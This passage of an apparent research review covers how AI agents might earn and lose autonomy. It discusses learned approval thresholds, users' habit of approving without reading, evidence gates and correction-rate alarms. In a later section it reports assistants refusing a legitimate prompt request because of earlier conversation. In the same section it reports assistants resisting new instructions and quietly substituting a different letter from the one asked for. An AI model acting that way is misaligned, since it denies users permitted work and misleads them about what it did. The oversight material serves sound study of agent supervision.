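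Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They had trained it on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer, replayed three times. It checked in six times, including at all four operations where another language model judged a check-in necessary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was given the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions and checked in at only two of the four. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still made four and Claude Code made none. These were single runs, and no real developer took part. Nobody has yet measured how fast Hedwig learns a person's preferences, or whether people who use it miss fewer bugs.

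### Estimating what the user would approve

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, gives the same idea a more explicit mathematical form:

P(user approves action x) = Φ(f(x))

Here f(x) is the user's unknown tolerance for the action in its context, and Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, turns it into a probability. A tolerance of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%. The system estimates f from her past decisions, giving more weight to recent ones, and assumes that similar actions have similar values. If she lets an agent write to one folder, the system also raises its estimate for the folder next to it, though by less. If she refuses to let the agent delete a database table, the system lowers its estimate for related deletions too.

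The system then allows actions whose estimated chance of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks those below a lower one, and asks about the rest. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, it would allow an action at 0.98 and ask about one at 0.50.

Ou tested this on a simulated supervisor over 1,500 decisions. In the validation phase, the system decided 68% of actions without asking and got 97.3% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately decided every action without asking but got only 69% right, so most of the benefit came from generalizing between similar actions. Over the scored part of the test, the system asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had asked about every action.

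Asking about random actions, though, led to slightly better decisions than asking the same number of questions about uncertain ones (78.4% right, against 76.5%). Ou's explanation is that once the system becomes confident about some kind of action, it never asks about it again, so it misses any later change in the supervisor's tolerance. An assistant that learns its own permissions therefore needs some random checks as well.

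A shopping study partly shows how many decisions an agent needs to learn such a boundary. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), 15 people played the part of a given shopper and judged whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or leave it. From 30 to 40 of one person's judgments, a simple learner predicted that person's other judgments with a median score of 0.79 (0.61 to 0.93 across people). The boundary it learned did not transfer between clothes and hotel bookings. Our user's assistant would see 40 decisions in a month, but it couldn't assume that what she permits for invitations also applies to train tickets.

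### Approval and competence

Ou's system and Hedwig both learn from the user's approvals, which show what she will tolerate but not whether the assistant does the task well. She may refuse a good action because she wants to do it herself, or approve a bad one because she didn't read it. Hedwig partly makes up for this by running the project's tests on each approved change and taking past failures into account, but no such tests exist for replies to invitations.

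People often approve an agent's requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the figures to support an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

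Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. At first its user notices 17% of the mistakes, so she corrects 1.7 answers in 100. Later she notices only 5% and corrects 0.5. The assistant hasn't improved, but a system that learns from her corrections would record a drop of about 70% in errors and ask her even less often.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, and would let people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If our user rejects a proposed meeting time, she may dislike that slot, or she may not want the assistant to propose times at all. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that when approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate.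 On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves everything without reading it has moved from Level 4 towards Level 5 without choosing to.

Rules that users write in advance don't solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared them with having users approve every action and with having a model review actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results for its 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. An assistant should therefore gain freedom based on answers the user gave without seeing its suggestion, and her approvals should determine only what she allows.

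### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people give Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest uninterrupted turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn was about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

Experience changed how people supervised the agent:

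| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may take every action without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

The two trends are consistent, because people who approve every action have little need to interrupt the agent, while those who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. Growing trust is one plausible cause of the change. But Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be people finding the setting they had wanted all along. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it before they become experienced.

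Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, the company cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Although that is a remarkable ability, a model that fails half the time still needs supervision, so the estimate doesn't show that users are too cautious.

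Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user, so later figures on unattended work will be weaker evidence of what users choose. The same announcement reported that people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users' attention is most useful when they review plans, which is consistent with the views of the engineers in the Hedwig survey who preferred check-ins at milestones.

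### Evidence required at each level

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements when an agent's performance data justify it. Angelidis and colleagues specify what those data might be for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. They use Feng and colleagues' five roles and attach evidence to each:

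| User's role | Example of the agent's work | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds images of the area | It reports when no suitable image exists |
| Collaborator | Drafts a flood map for an analyst to edit | Accuracy, with a map of the uncertainty |
| Consultant | Runs a longer analysis with checkpoints | Repeated success on past disasters, and sensible refusals |
| Approver | Prepares a map for release | Agreement with analysts in silent runs, and claims that others can recheck |
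| Observer | Does low-risk jobs such as screening out cloudy images | Continuous monitoring, with permission withdrawn if performance drifts |

No agent has formally passed even the first gate, which requires an agent to succeed repeatedly on benchmark tasks and decline impossible ones. None has been tested for it, because no benchmark reports both measures. Of the 12 benchmark studies that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, one repeated its runs, three included impossible tasks and none measured calibration.

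Existing scores are a poor substitute. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks, with a score of 0.55, but rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only the operator and collaborator roles. Their protocol specifies what to measure but leaves the pass marks to the emergency services.

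### What should reopen a declaration

A declaration covers one version of an assistant, one set of conditions and one user's habits at the time of the test. Four kinds of change should reopen it:

| Change | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The user's habits change | Ask about the affected invitations until it has learned and tested the new habit |
| A new kind of invitation arrives | Leave that kind to her and carry on with the others |
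| The vendor replaces the model | Keep the old version until the new one has passed a comparison on past invitations |
| She corrects it more often | Stop acting alone on the affected invitations while somebody finds the cause |

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a proposal from the company Pheo, separates three causes of a decline because each needs a different remedy. If the person's way of working has changed, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has got worse, the developer should restore an earlier version and review its work more often. If the standard of judgement has changed, the old record needs rescoring. Our user might start rejecting 8:30 meetings because of the school run, because an update broke the assistant's handling of time zones, or because she now counts a curt reply as a mistake.

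A change in habit may take weeks to show up in the record, and even ConformalDAgger, which is designed to detect such changes, needs her feedback. A direct instruction should take effect at once, but assistants with long memories don't always follow it. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected 118 public reports of problems with AI assistants and users' intentions. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Yang then reproduced the pattern with six models. They generally stuck to positions from the earlier conversation. Some openly resisted the new request, and others delivered something different from what the user had asked for.

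In an experiment with 360 people, an assistant was more effective at changing what people did when it quietly substituted a different action than when it resisted openly. When it produced a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% sent the letter. Eleven of those who sent it still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions.

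If we counted corrections, we would record most of those substituted letters as successes. So if our user says she now wants to accept Friday afternoon meetings, the assistant should suspend its old rule immediately, without waiting for her to correct it. It can remind her that she used to move those meetings, but it should not keep moving them.

### An alarm on the correction rate

For changes that nobody announces, the assistant needs an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, works well with a small stream of decisions. Suppose the declared error rate is 3% and the user would want to know if it reached 10%. The assistant keeps a tally that starts at zero:

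- Each correction adds 16 points.
- Each answer she leaves alone takes away 1 point, but the tally never goes below zero.
- The alarm sounds at 40 points.

The ratio of 16 to 1 comes from comparing how well the two error rates explain each result. Three corrections within 11 answers set off the alarm, as do four within 28. At 40 answers a month, and if mistakes are independent, it sounds after these average times:

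| Share of answers she corrects | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 3% | 707 answers, or about 18 months |
| 6% | 124 answers, or about 3 months |
| 10% | 47 answers, or about 5 weeks |

At 3%, the alarm is false. Raising the limit above 40 points would make false alarms rarer but slow down the real ones.

The alarm depends on her noticing mistakes. If the true error rate rises to 10% but she catches only half the errors, the tally will show a rate of 5%, and the alarm will take about 187 answers to go off, or more than four and a half months instead of five weeks. Continuing the random sample of hidden answers from the test would show how many errors she misses. Serious mistakes shouldn't go into the tally, because one wrongly refused client is reason enough to stop the assistant from answering clients.

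### Stepping down and returning

Weber and Taneja let the system reduce its own authority automatically but require a person's recorded consent for any increase. This asymmetry makes sense for our assistant because an unnecessary reduction wastes less time than a missed one. If a false alarm sends the assistant back to making suggestions for a month, its user spends about 11 minutes handling them. If the assistant keeps acting alone at an error rate of 10% instead of 3%, the extra mistakes waste about 56 minutes a month, at 20 minutes each.

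The assistant can lose freedom in small steps, and only for the affected kind of invitation. If it was sending answers on its own, it can return to suggesting them, and if the suggestions are also poor, it can go back to silent runs. Anthropic uses a simple version of this in Claude Code's auto mode. When the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program returns to asking the user for approval.

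Under Weber and Taneja's rules, an agent can regain its authority only if the person consents and its correction rate is both below a set limit and lower than it was three test periods earlier. An agent with no corrections in either period could never be promoted, because its rate can't fall. A fixed pass mark on new cases avoids this. Weber and Taneja also don't specify the limits, and their small pilot didn't test the demotion rule.

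The user must also be able to take the work back. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person needs to regain competent control, what information the agent passes on and what it does in the meantime. When the calendar assistant steps down, it should stop sending answers and give her a list of the times it has proposed to people who haven't replied. Otherwise she may offer someone else a slot that a client is about to accept.
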